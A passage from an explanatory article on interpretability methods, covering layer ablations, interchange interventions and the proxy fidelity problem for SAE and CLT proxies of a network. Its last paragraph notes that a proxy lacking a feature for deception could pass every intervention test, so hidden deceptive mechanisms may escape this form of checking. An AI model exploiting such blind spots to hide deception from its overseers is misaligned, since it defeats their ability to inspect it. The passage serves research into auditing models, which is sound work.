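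Cutting the link between layer 0 and layer 1 is a larger version of the same test. The researcher subtracts layer 0's output from layer 1's input but leaves it in the residual stream for everything else. Only the network's answer changes, as when a researcher erases e. The test works even where the derivatives happen to match, because it removes the whole intermediate result instead of changing it slightly.

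In a language model, the researcher could subtract one MLP's entire output from a later MLP's input, but that would also remove everything else the first MLP had computed. Removing a single feature's direction is more precise, but requires knowing where the model stores the result. Other layers may also supply the same information or compensate for its loss, so the model may have been using the link even if the prediction stays the same after the removal.

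### Training for the same causes

Barez and colleagues call the general difficulty the proxy fidelity problem, where a proxy is any readable model that stands in for the original, such as a set of SAEs or a CLT. They propose, among other things, using interchange interventions, in which a researcher takes an internal value from one run of a network and inserts it into another run.

Suppose a network calculates (2 + 3) × 4 by adding first. Its intermediate value is 5 and its answer is 20. On (1 + 6) × 4, the intermediate value is 7. If a researcher inserts that 7 into the first run, the answer should become 28. A network that calculates 2 × 4 and 3 × 4 separately never calculates 2 + 3, so it has no 5 to replace and the same swap wouldn't work.

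A researcher could test a proxy by swapping the strength of one of its features between two prompts, making the corresponding change in the original model, and comparing the results. Barez and colleagues propose also using such comparisons in training, with a loss that would penalise the proxy when an internal change has different consequences in the two models, even if their ordinary outputs agree. This goes further than Jacobian matching because the changes can be large and their effects can pass through several layers.

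Training on interventions would make them weaker evidence, just as training on KL divergence makes a low KL weaker evidence. Researchers would need to keep some kinds of intervention out of training and use them only for testing. They would also have to decide which change in the original corresponds to each intervention. The obvious choice is to move the original's activation along the feature's decoder direction, but this assumes that the original stores the same quantity along that direction.

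Barez and colleagues also call for a mathematical bound on how much a proxy's internal computation can differ from the original's for a given reconstruction error. The toy examples suggest that such a bound would need further assumptions, because the lookup CLT has no reconstruction error and still leaves out a step. A useful bound would probably have to assume that the dictionary is limited in size, that features can't write to later layers, or that the derivatives match.

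Interventions also test only the mechanisms that someone thinks to perturb. If a proxy has no feature for deception, its graph contains nothing to suppress or swap, and every test of the features it does have could still succeed. Perturbing the original model in random directions might reveal a response that the proxy lacks, but a random direction in a space of thousands of dimensions is unlikely to affect any one mechanism much.
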